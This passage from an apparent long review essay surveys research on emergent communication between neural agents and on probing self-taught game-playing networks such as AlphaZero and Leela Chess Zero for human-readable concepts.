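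This is good news for readability, but even the largest of these agents was tiny by current standards. Bailey and colleagues found that most speakers in the studies they reviewed have fewer than 5.6 million connections, several orders of magnitude fewer than a modern language model. They also describe a study led by Chaabouni and Florian Strub in which the listener had to pick out a photograph from among more than 1,000 others. Accuracy on new images was 76 per cent with ordinary training and over 98 per cent with a method that keeps the agents' behaviour from changing too abruptly. Topographic similarity was a poor predictor of which agents would succeed. The researchers also warned that methods for making codes more compositional in toy worlds might not help in realistic ones, and might even hurt.

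A narrow channel can encourage a compositional code, but one that is too narrow prevents any code from forming, so the memory argument is too simple here as well. According to the survey, a compositional code appears only if the agents' vocabulary is smaller than the number of things they have to describe. Yet in the 2020 experiments by Chaabouni and colleagues, agents in large worlds needed on average about six times as many possible messages as objects before they could learn at all. Several studies in the survey also found that allowing longer messages helped. A small set of symbols seems to encourage agents to reuse them, which they can't do if messages are too short.

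Changing what the agents talk about has worked better than restricting the channel. In the basic game, the speaker describes a single object, so any message that identifies it is enough. In 2021, Jesse Mu and Noah Goodman had the speaker describe a set of objects with something in common, such as several red triangles of different sizes. The survey reports that this raised topographic similarity, and that having the speaker and listener see different examples from the set raised it further.

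*CTD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) turned this into a two-step method, "composition through decomposition". In the first step, the speaker sees groups of objects that have exactly one thing in common. For a blue circle and a blue square, the only message that fits both is one for "blue". The speaker picks its symbols from a codebook, a short list of activity patterns that training adjusts until each stands for one recurring feature. In the second step, the agents describe whole objects by combining entries from the codebook.

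The results were much better than earlier ones. On images of coloured shapes, the listener identified 99 per cent of targets whose descriptions were new to the agents, and each of the 17 concepts in the data had exactly one symbol. Without the first step, accuracy was 26 per cent. On a set of artificial objects with five attributes, agents that had completed only the first step described whole objects perfectly. Results were weaker on photographs of everyday scenes.

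The results depended heavily on the data. In one comparison, the researchers encoded the same kind of five-attribute information in QR codes, the square barcodes that phones read, where no visible part corresponds to any one attribute. Without the first step, the agents still identified 98 per cent of targets, but their symbols matched the attributes at only 0.17 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so they evidently had some other way to tell the images apart. Adding the first step did not improve the match.

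The method has a serious limitation for our question, because the researchers grouped the examples, such as a blue circle with a blue square, by the concepts they wanted the agents to learn. They also matched the size of the codebook to the number of concepts and the length of the messages to the number of attributes. Sorting examples by concept is a form of labelling, so these agents did learn from human data in the sense that matters here. The code was readable because people chose the distinctions in advance. Carmeli and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a set of basic concepts, and say the next step is to get the speaker to find them without supervision.

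### Private conventions in Hanabi

The rules of the cooperative card game Hanabi fix what each hint means, and agents then build a private code on top of those meanings. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. They try to lay down the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a turn and a token to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. Human groups add conventions, such as taking a hint about a single card to mean "play this one".

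Agents that learn by self-play add conventions too, but theirs can be completely arbitrary. A pair might use a hint about red to mean "play your first card", whatever that card is. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues studied the consequences in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Self-play agents averaged about 24 points with their training partners, but between 2 and 3 with agents from separate runs of the same training.

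A simpler game illustrates the problem. Two players each pull one of ten levers and earn money only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine and earn 1 every time. But agents from separate training runs have probably settled on different levers. They match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would do better with the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one they can both single out.

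With Other-Play, agents find this answer without human examples. Self-play searches for the strategy π that scores highest when paired with a copy of itself, a score written J(π, π). Other-Play randomly relabels the game for one of the two partners and searches for the strategy with the highest average J(π, φ(π)), where φ is the relabelling. The relabelling can swap only things that are interchangeable under the rules. In Hanabi these are the five colours, which gives 120 relabellings. Training eliminates conventions specific to red, because the card one agent sees as red usually has a different colour for its partner, and the convention then fails.

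Agents trained this way averaged about 22 points when paired with agents from other training runs, although part of the improvement came from an extra training task, predicting which of their own cards were playable. In a small test with 20 human players, they averaged about 16 points, compared with about 9 for an ordinary self-play agent.

The method removes only the arbitrariness that researchers can specify. The numbers on the cards are not interchangeable, because a 1 has to come before a 2, and relabelling might therefore not remove an odd convention about numbers. Still, the method is one of the few ways to make a code easier for outsiders to understand without showing the agents what people do.

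### An unreadable code or unreadable concepts?

A Hanabi agent uses its strange hint about red to convey that a certain card is safe to play. Every human player understands that concept, even though the code for it is private. The homesigns that the mothers could not read also expressed ordinary concepts. To find out about the agents' concepts, researchers have to look inside the agents.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied agents that communicated about photographs. They repeated two games by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues, in which the speaker saw pictures of two different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and used one symbol to indicate the target. The listener saw the same two pictures in the first game, but a different beaver and a different bayonet in the second, so details of a particular picture should have been useless there. Lazaridou and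 colleagues had found preliminary signs that the symbols in the second game stood for kinds of object.

Bouchacourt and Baroni compared which pictures each agent represented as similar. In the first game, the two agents' similarities matched almost perfectly, at 0.98 where 1 is complete agreement. But they matched the input's similarities at only 0.33, even though the input came from a vision network that had learned from human labels and already grouped pictures largely by kind. For example, two pictures of avocados that were very similar in the input became dissimilar in the agents, while a cabin in a field and a telephone, which had almost nothing in common in the input, became nearly identical. The second game's results were similar but milder.

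Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the image data with random noise. Agents from the first game still picked the right target 95 per cent of the time, and agents from the second 87 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers conclude that the agents were comparing the two inputs on some low-level property and had not extracted concepts such as "dog" or "chair".

*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) calls this unsurprising, because an easy way to win such games is to compute something like a hash code from the image. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's raw data. It identifies the file but doesn't describe its contents, so a reader can't tell from the hash whether the picture shows a dog.

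The agents' success on noise is not decisive evidence that they used unfamiliar concepts, because two people could also succeed by agreeing to signal "the brighter one", and brightness is a familiar concept. When the researchers swapped the target in a pair of noise inputs, the speaker changed its symbol more than 99 per cent of the time, as we would expect if it was comparing the inputs in this way. The telephone and the cabin are better evidence that the agents grouped things in an unfamiliar way. But Bouchacourt and Baroni measured similarity and did not train probes, so "dog" might still have been decodable from the agents' representations, and no one has shown that people could not learn whatever property the agents used.

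People can also make the opposite mistake and read a familiar concept into a code that expresses an unfamiliar one. In a 2017 experiment that Bailey and colleagues reproduce, Serhii Havrylov and Ivan Titov found that a message beginning with symbol 5747 generally meant that the picture contained an animal. But the agent sending the message could have been responding to fur, or to the grass that animals tend to stand on. To find out, someone would have to test it on pictures of a toy bear or an empty field.

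Few of these experiments could have revealed an alien concept. When the agents received colour and shape as separate inputs, people had already divided up the world for them. When they received photographs, they usually saw them through a fixed, separately trained vision network, as *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out. Those results show how a code relates to that network's output, not how the agents themselves would have learned to see.

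## Why do children's inventions look human when agents' codes often do not?

A deaf child who invents homesign has a human brain and body, a family, and reasons to ask for food or share a joke. Artificial agents have none of these, and Bailey and colleagues call the languages these agents invent non-human "in a profound sense". Because the children and the agents differ in so many ways, we can't tell from a simple comparison which difference matters.

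Researchers have proposed several explanations. People may be born with concepts that agents lack. People also have limited memories and find long messages tiring, and their languages have to be learnable by newcomers and usable by whole communities.

A lone homesigner is evidence against the last two as the main explanation. Nobody learns the child's gestures as a first language, and only the child uses them fluently. Yet homesigners break scenes into parts and order their gestures consistently. New learners and a larger community can improve a language, as they did in Nicaragua, but something else must start it.

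### Concepts that may come with the brain

One possible explanation is core knowledge, Elizabeth Spelke's name for a set of systems that guide thinking from infancy. *Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007) draws on research with infants, adult non-human primates and people in diverse cultures, and concludes that human knowledge rests on at least four such systems, for objects, living beings that act, numbers and geometrical forms. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2023) lists six, adding places and social beings. Each system works automatically and unconsciously on its own kind of thing.

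If Spelke is right, a homesigner already sees a scene as containing someone who acts and something acted on, and only has to find gestures for them. Core knowledge may also make some relations stand out. *Cross-linguistic regularities and learner biases reflect “core” mechanics* argues that people naturally notice when one object contains another more than when one hides another, although the two can look similar. A network that receives only pixels has no obvious reason to treat them differently unless its task depends on the difference.

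The evidence from infants and other primates shows that these distinctions don't require language. It is less clear that they are inborn, because even a young infant has spent months watching objects and people. Someone who thinks every learner gets the same concepts from the world could say that infants learn these first.

A direct test would be to give artificial agents some core knowledge and see whether their languages became more human. *Simulating the Emergence of Differential Case Marking with Communicating Neural-Network Agents* (2025) comes close to proposing this. Some languages mark the object of a sentence only when it is an unusual kind. Spanish, for instance, puts "a" before a particular person but usually not before a thing. The study's agents could learn which nouns were typical objects only from the statistics of an artificial language, whereas people in similar experiments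 already knew which nouns referred to living things. The paper suggests giving agents this knowledge by starting them with word meanings learned from large text collections. That might well make their languages more human, but it would add human data, so it couldn't tell us whether a self-taught system would form the concept of a living thing.

### Passing a code along a chain

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested whether passing a language from person to person can give it a structure that nobody designed. They made 27 pictures from three colours, three shapes and three kinds of motion, and named each with a random string of letters. The first participant studied about half of the pictures with their names and then had to name all 27. The second studied about half of the first participant's answers, and so on through a chain of ten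 people, a procedure called iterated learning. None of the participants guessed that they were part of a chain, and many didn't notice that the test included pictures they had not seen.

In four chains, people made fewer and fewer errors copying the language, and the number of different names fell from 27 to between two and five. In one chain, the eighth participant called everything that moved horizontally "tuge" and everything that spiralled "poi", and used three other words for bouncing objects, one for each shape. A newcomer can learn these five words from half of the pictures, but the words don't distinguish a red spiralling square from a blue spiralling circle.

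Kirby and colleagues then ran four more chains, but whenever a name had come to cover several pictures, they showed the next participant only one of those pictures. The final languages in these chains had between 12 and 23 names. In one chain, each name came to have a part for colour, a part for shape and a part for motion, except "renana", the name for a bouncing red circle.

A name survives this process only if the next person can learn or guess it from incomplete evidence, and names built from reusable parts are easy to guess. But the researchers had chosen the colours, shapes and motions, and the participants already spoke a language that could describe all three. The experiment therefore explains how a code comes to fit people's concepts, but not where those concepts come from. The process itself does not seem to require language, since *Cultural evolution of systematically structured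 behaviour in a non-human primate* describes a similar development in animals that have none.

What survives in a chain also depends on who is learning. In earlier mathematical models, in which learners update their beliefs by the rules of probability, the starting language eventually has no influence at all. The outcome depends entirely on the learners' initial biases. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, found something similar in very simple neural networks. They stopped each network's training early and used its output to train the next. In a network with one layer of connections, the strength of any pattern in the code is approximately

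strength after n learners = original strength × (1 − e^(−δt/τ))^n

where t is the training time, τ sets the speed of learning, and δ measures how much the inputs vary along that pattern. If each learner acquires 90 per cent of a pattern's strength before training stops, the tenth has only 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, of the original. Every pattern fades in this way until nothing of the language remains. Networks with more layers can do better, because they learn some patterns well before others. They pass on the easy ones and lose the difficult ones, which in these simulations left a more compositional code.

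Iterated learning thus amplifies whatever the learners find easy. A chain of people or networks will produce a code that suits its members, and a code that suits networks need not suit people.

Reusable parts probably suit people because human memory is limited. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) asked participants to memorise meaningless sequences and recall them one by one. Each person's recollections became the next person's material. The sequences came to share some of the statistical properties of language, even though nobody was trying to communicate.

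### Groups of four and groups of eight

Kirby's participants copied a language without using it to talk to anyone. In *Larger communities create more systematic languages*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari had 144 Dutch-speaking adults invent languages through conversation, in groups of four or eight. One participant typed made-up words to describe a scene in which an unfamiliar shape moved in some direction, and a partner tried to pick out that scene from eight. Participants took turns describing and guessing, and changed partners every round, in a session of about five hours. Each scene also had its own blue pattern, so a group could have given every scene a separate name.

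Some of the small groups never got much beyond separate names. The large groups consistently developed more systematic languages, and faster. In one of them, "wowo-ik" meant that a particular shape ("wowo") was moving up ("i") and to the right ("k"). Members of large groups spent half as much time with each partner, but by the end they agreed on their descriptions as well as members of small groups did. Variety seems to have caused the extra structure. Structure grew most after rounds in which people used many different descriptions for the same scene, presumably because a rule is easier to remember than a long list of variants.

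The groups divided up direction in different ways. Many combined a part for up or down with a part for left or right, while others had a separate part for each direction, as on a clock face. The inventors all had human brains and the same native language, so these were not enough to determine which concepts of direction they would use. Both systems are still easy for an outsider to learn.

### What happens when agents get human limits

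*Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2022) compared these results with experiments on artificial agents. The agents also learned compositional codes more easily. But unlike people, they seemed able to describe new objects just as well without compositional codes, and larger groups did not produce more systematic ones.

Galke and colleagues attributed the difference to two human limits that the agents lacked. Networks usually have enough capacity to memorise a different code for every partner, so they have little need for a rule. And in almost all the experiments, each agent only spoke or only listened, while people do both. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (Galke and Raviv, 2024) later reviewed what happened when researchers added various limits.

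| What people do | What agents did at first | What brought agents closer to people |
|---|---|---|
| Use short words for common things | Used long messages for common things | A cost for long messages and a listener that tries to guess early |
| Reliably develop codes with reusable parts | Developed such codes only sometimes | Resetting agents from time to time, so that they have to learn the code again |
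| Develop more systematic codes in larger groups | Showed no consistent effect of group size | Agents that learn at different speeds, or that both speak and listen |

The mismatch over new objects may have come from measuring compositionality with topographic similarity, a score that falls when a code has synonyms. Galke and Raviv describe a reanalysis by Conklin and Smith, who allowed for synonyms and found that compositional codes did help agents describe new objects.

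Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024), in *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure*, tested the same point by training 1,000 small networks from scratch, 100 on each of ten languages that people had invented in a group experiment like the one above. The more systematic the language, the more systematically the networks named new scenes, and the closer their names were to those that human learners gave. For one new scene in a fairly systematic language, a person and a network both produced "fas-a". In one of the least systematic languages, a person produced "kokoke" and a network produced "seefe". People and networks both appear to benefit from regular codes, but because people had invented the languages, the experiment doesn't show that networks would invent similar ones.

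Giving agents a human limit can also make them behave less like people. Speakers tend to choose word orders that keep grammatically related words close together. They place short phrases before long ones in languages that put the verb first, and long phrases before short ones in languages that put it last. In *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations*, Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues (2026) taught agents artificial languages in which both orders were equally common and then let them communicate.

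The agents came to put short phrases first, whether the verb came at the start or the end of the sentence. This matched the human preference in verb-first languages, where 38 of 40 runs went that way, but moved away from it in verb-last languages. Halving the size of the speaker's network, which was meant to imitate the limits of human memory, exaggerated the networks' existing tendency in both kinds of language, at least for a time. The agents moved towards the human pattern in both only when Zhang and colleagues rewarded messages that a listener could interpret word by word, which they tried with just one type of network.

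Restricting the alphabet has worked better. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (Gilberti, Storks and Dai, 2025) gave agents only a few symbols, much as spoken languages have only a few dozen sounds. This encouraged the agents to join meaningful parts end to end, as English joins "walk" and "-ed". The agents also tended to express several grammatical attributes in one part, as Spanish does in "hablo" ("I speak"), where the final "o" marks both the speaker and the present tense.

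The clearest recent result comes from letting each agent both speak and listen. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of ten agents that used single symbols to refer to photographs of celebrities. In one group, the agents switched roles and learned to imitate the speakers they heard. In the other, half always spoke and half always listened. Once training had brought both groups to 95 per cent success, two speakers shown the same scene chose the same symbol 74 per cent of the time in the first group and 16 per cent in the second, where the listeners had learned each speaker's private code.

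In a further experiment with colours, newcomers needed about 10,000 rounds to learn the language of a population that had not practised imitation, and fewer than 5,000 to learn that of one that had imitated heavily. Group size hardly mattered in a game with photographs of everyday objects, where agreement was between 91 and 92 per cent for populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. This doesn't contradict Raviv's results, which concern how systematic a language is, because each message in the game was a single symbol and had no parts to arrange.

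Toquebiau and colleagues also compared the agents' symbols for faces with human labels for the photographs, which were never shown to the agents. The symbols did not match single labels. One went with smiling, young and blond faces, for example, and another with grey-haired men. We can easily describe these groupings, so they are hardly alien. But the agents agreed among themselves without adopting the distinctions in the human labels, so agreement within a group is poor evidence that outsiders will find its concepts familiar.

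None of these changes gives an agent a body or a child's needs. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) comes closer by making agents forage together, which requires them to perceive, remember and act as well as communicate. Such experiments can test whether shared needs make a code more human, although people still choose what the agents need and what their world contains.

### How far the children's case reaches

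Homesign shows that children can form some human concepts without a language to learn them from. But deaf children still have a human brain, body and way of life, so homesign does not show whether a machine without these would form the same concepts. The opposite result would have been more informative. If the children had invented gestures for distinctions that the rest of us could not grasp, we would have little hope of understanding a learner that has even less in common with us. The fact that we can understand their gestures removes that reason for pessimism, but it gives only weak grounds for optimism.

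Homesigners distinguish doers from things acted on without learning the distinction from a language, so a machine trained without human data might draw it too. But the machine would not share the children's core knowledge, their limited memory or the effort of gesturing, and it would share their world only if its training environment resembled that world.

The experiments with agents are more directly relevant to machines because they change the learner itself. They show that researchers can make an artificial code shorter, more regular or more widely shared without human examples, but they provide much less evidence about the concepts behind the codes.

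Most of these methods also have no counterpart in self-play. No partner has to understand AlphaZero's internal activity and no newcomer has to learn to read it, so nothing in its training rewards representations that are easy to follow. AlphaZero does play the same game as humans, so if its concepts resemble theirs, the shared game is a more likely explanation than whatever makes homesign readable.

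## Does a system that taught itself chess hold human chess concepts?

The convergence view predicts that AlphaZero's network contains many of the concepts chess players use. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested this prediction with thousands of probes in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. Their team came mostly from DeepMind and Google and included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.

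### How the probes worked

AlphaZero's network passes each position through 20 layers, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers, 256 for each of the 64 squares. McGrath and colleagues studied this network without the search that normally accompanies it, which leaves out much of the program's strength. In a tournament run by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, AlphaZero rated 2,470 Elo with search and 1,777 when it played the move the network ranked first.

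McGrath's team needed concepts that a computer could calculate for any position. They took some from Stockfish 8, which evaluates a position by adding up scores for features such as material (the worth of each side's pieces), mobility (how many squares the pieces attack), threats and king safety. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins, isolated pawns and the bishop pair. Every concept was therefore a formula, and a formula for king safety is only a programmer's approximation of what players mean by it.

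The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. The researchers trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions and tested it on others.

If z is the list of 16,384 numbers that a layer produces for a position, the probe's estimate of a concept is

estimate = w · z + b

where w contains one weight for each number, w · z multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts this sum into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise

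average of (estimate − true value)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the weights)

The second term penalises large weights, so most weights end up at zero and the probe relies on a small part of the layer. A more powerful probe might itself compute king safety from the pieces' positions, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

The score for a numerical concept is r², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. At an r² of 0.75, the typical error is half that of guessing the average. Yes-or-no concepts use a similar scale, where 50 per cent accuracy scores 0 and 90 per cent scores 0.8.

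For comparison, the team also fitted the probes to the raw input and to the untrained network. A network can't add information about the position to its input, but it can rearrange that information so that a simple probe can extract it. The team also fitted probes to random numbers, in case 16,384 inputs were enough to fit anything. Those probes scored zero at every layer.

### What the probes found

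Many concepts were hard to decode from the raw board or the untrained network but much easier after training. Probes predicted Stockfish's overall score of a position with an r² above 0.75 by the tenth layer. They could also detect whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, and whether the opponent could checkmate immediately if it were their turn. To represent that checkmate threat, the network has to compute the opponent's moves as well as its own.

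Scores usually rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. Part of the rise comes from the network's design, because each layer combines information only from nearby squares. It therefore takes several layers to detect a bishop's attack across the whole board.

The probes never decoded some concepts well, including several that involve pawns, such as the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as the player's only bishop. There are usually more pawns than other pieces, so a probe restricted to a few weights may have missed information that was there.

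Other concepts became harder to decode in the later layers. Stockfish's score for threats was easiest to decode from an early layer of the trained network, and it also became harder to decode late in training, as AlphaZero got stronger. This would fit with a system's concepts becoming more alien once it surpasses people, but the later layers may instead have discarded the information after using it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

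Some of the probes' largest errors came from a difference between AlphaZero's network and Stockfish's formula that any chess player can understand. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a longer early version of the study, examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because its search plays out the exchange before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network needs to take the capture into account.

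### The order of learning

The team probed the network at many points during its million training steps, each of which adjusts the connections using 4,096 positions. They also checked which concepts best predicted the network's own estimate of who would win, v, by fitting

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

where c is a list of concept scores and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Kramnik separately compared the network's successive stages by looking at 100 games between each stage and the next. He gave his opinions before seeing the other results.

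| Training steps | In the network | In its games, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material begins to predict the estimate of who will win | Crude sense of what pieces are worth; loses material in exchanges |
| 32,000 | Many concepts become decodable; king safety, threats and mobility begin to predict the estimate | Solid grasp of material; misjudges attacks on the king |
| 64,000 | Stockfish's overall score becomes decodable with r² above 0.75 | Better at king safety; gives up material for an attack |
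| 128,000 | The weights on the pieces approach their conventional values | Much better at judging which attacks will succeed |

Like the network, beginners learn the value of the pieces first. Kramnik's assessment agrees with the measurements, which is reassuring because he judged the games without looking at the network's activity. A second training run from a different random start produced very similar results for the concepts, so the findings were not an accident of one run.

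Separate training runs arrived at similar concepts but made different choices between moves of similar quality. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, and experts see little difference in quality between them. Two of four runs put about 90 per cent of their preference on the Berlin defence, which moves a knight, and the other two put nearly as much on a pawn move.

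AlphaZero's openings did not retrace human history either. In the 135 recorded games from before 1800, nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and later players gradually tried more alternatives. AlphaZero went the other way. A measure called entropy makes the two comparable:

| | First-move entropy at the start | First-move entropy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, before 1800 and in the late twentieth century | 0.33 bits | 1.87 bits |
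| AlphaZero, before and after training (three runs) | 4.32 bits | 2.76 to 3.02 bits |

An even choice among all 20 possible first moves has an entropy of 4.32 bits, and 1.87 bits is about as varied as an even choice among four. The opposite trends in network and human play are weak evidence about concepts, because an untrained network has no preferences and can only narrow its choices, whereas the human record begins with people who already had habits. The training games also included deliberate randomness, which kept some probability on every move.

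Players long thought the Berlin defence slightly worse for Black, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. In the training runs where AlphaZero came to prefer it, it did so soon after learning the basics. It reached a modern human opinion without passing through the older ones, perhaps because it had no tradition to overcome.

### From decoding to use

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the probes recovered most concepts only in part, and that no r² threshold determines whether a network has a concept. A probe may also have detected something that often occurs with the concept instead of the concept itself. In human games, for example, a safe king has often castled, so a probe for king safety could partly be detecting castled kings. Testing on new positions would not reveal this mistake if those positions also came from human games.

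They also say that probing can show that a concept correlates with the network's activity, but not that the network uses the concept. The fit between concepts and the network's estimate has the same weakness. Changing the board to test for use would alter other concepts too. For example, removing a queen that shields its own king would put the king in check. Altering the network's activity avoids this, but it might put the network in a state that no real position produces, and the output might then be meaningless.

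*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing whether a system uses human concepts, with an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex. Hex players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and the first to connect their two sides with an unbroken chain wins. Human players have named many useful patterns, such as the "bridge", in which two pieces have two empty cells between them and either cell would join them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other.

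Lovering and colleagues probed for nine such patterns. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns. The trained network scored clearly better than this control for most patterns. They then built positions in which the agent would win if it used a given pattern correctly and otherwise lose. By the end of training, the agent passed these tests for all the patterns that help to connect pieces.

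The trained agent did worse with "dead cells", which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. People learn never to play in them, but the agent still did in about a quarter of the tests. It made these wasted moves at the end of games, when they often made no difference to who won. Because it was rewarded only for winning, it had little reason to learn a concept that helps people play efficiently. People and machines that play the same game can therefore learn different concepts if they are rewarded for different things.

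The agent's play improved before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search found the patterns first and the network learned them as it was trained to predict the search's choices. They didn't alter the network's activity, so they could not show that the patterns the probes detected caused the winning moves. They also point out that the agent could pass every winning test just by recognising that the opponent was about to complete a chain.

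### Do human games make a difference?

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) compared a Go network that learned from recorded games with one that learned by self-play. They collected about 9,500 games that volunteers had annotated to help other players, then trained probes to predict from each network's activity whether the comment on a position would contain a given Go term.

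One network learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games, and the other, ELF OpenGo, learned by self-play. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction.

| Term | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a piece approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari (a threat to capture) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye (a surrounded empty space) | 0.67 | 0.73 |
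| Up (towards the centre) | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The two networks' scores correlated at 0.97 across all the words, and the self-play network usually did slightly better. A network evidently does not need human games to represent the concepts Go players talk about.

But the correlation overstates how alike the two networks are. "Up" has many ordinary meanings, so it is hard to predict from any network whether a comment will contain it, while "pincer" nearly always refers to one kind of position. Such differences between words would produce some correlation even if the networks had little in common. The low scores are not very informative either, because commentators often don't mention an eye that everyone can see. When Tomlin and colleagues used simple rules to detect walls, cuts, eyes and ladders on the board, the average scores rose to 0.96 and 0.98.

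### Looking ahead in Leela

The best evidence that a self-taught chess network uses a human concept comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Human players often choose a move because of the move they plan to make after the opponent replies. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether Leela's network does something similar without search. The version they studied was trained on the search results of an earlier Leela network, not on human games.

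The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must take it, which allows a rook to give checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the square the rook will move to should affect whether the network chooses the knight move.

The experiment had three steps:

1. Make a second version of the puzzle with a small change, such as an extra piece, that strongly affects Leela's preferred move but hardly affects the weaker network's.
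2. Run Leela on the original puzzle, but at one layer replace the activity for a single square with the activity from the changed version.
3. Measure how much less likely Leela becomes to choose the correct first move.

Replacing the tenth-layer activity for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the correct move's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in its favour) by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The changed square and the destination of the first move also matter, for obvious reasons. Of the remaining squares, replacing the activity for the most influential one reduced the log-odds by only 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

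Jenner and colleagues also found one way this information travels between squares. Leela uses attention, a mechanism that controls how much information passes from each square to every other. One part of this mechanism often carried information from the destination of the second move back to the destination of the first. The network has about 1.5 million attention values, and setting only the one for this connection to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe correctly identified the destination of the second move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent in a network with random connections.

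Every chess player has the concept of "the square I'll move to next." Researchers can decode it from Leela, and altering it changes what Leela does, so it meets the standard for a readable concept. They tested only hard puzzles chosen because they were likely to require look-ahead. The result doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions, or whether it compares several plans.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How it does so depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and concluded that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. Finding look-ahead inside a network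 therefore doesn't show that it determines the move.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for a wider range of concepts in a newer Leela network. It separated the network's activity into thousands of recurring features, using a method that needs no labels, then described some of them in chess terms and checked each description against the rules. One feature is active on squares that a player's bishop can reach. The description was correct for 98.7 per cent of the squares where the feature was active, and the feature was active on 85.8 per cent of the squares that fitted the description.

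Descriptions of tactical features were less complete. Lin and colleagues describe one feature as marking where the opponent's queen threatens immediate checkmate. That description was right 67 per cent of the time when the feature was active, but the feature was active for only 10 per cent of such threats. It may represent a special kind of threat that players have no separate word for. The published list is a selection of features that people could interpret, so we can't tell from it what share of the network people can describe.

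Lin and colleagues also removed features and measured how the probabilities of moves changed. In one position, White could give checkmate with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture. They traced the mate's low probability to features that exaggerated the importance of a pawn's defensive duties. A chess teacher might explain a pupil's mistake in the same way, but this explanation is based on the effects of changing the network.

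### Are the deep layers alien?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a chess network for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where pawns protect a knight). Their best probe was about 85 per cent accurate in the early layers, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent. They concluded that the deeper layers, which produce the strong play, drift towards "alien representations".

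This network is the largest model built by Ruoss and colleagues, who trained it on positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16 labeled every legal move with an estimated chance of winning, and it had itself learned partly from an older version that used human rules of thumb. So the network did not teach itself chess, and although it did not learn to copy human moves, it had plenty of human data. If its deep layers really are alien, then human data don't keep a network's concepts human, but this is not direct evidence about learning without such data.

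The high scores in the early layers may also be misleading. The model receives a position and a proposed move, and predicts the chance of winning after that move. Two of the three kinds of probe read only the activity at the move's place in the input. Two of the six concepts are pawn advances, one for each side of the board, so when the proposed move is such an advance, a probe might identify the concept from the move alone. McGrath's controls would have helped detect this, but Lomasov and colleagues report no scores for the raw input or an untrained network.

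The fall in accuracy has an ordinary explanation too. By the last layers, that place needs to hold only the chance of winning. Losing other information there would not mean that the model's concept of the centre was alien. Ruoss and colleagues report that the model has 16 layers, so layer 15 is almost at the output. The model might have discarded information about the centre by then, or might still keep it at the places that hold the board, which those two probes did not read.

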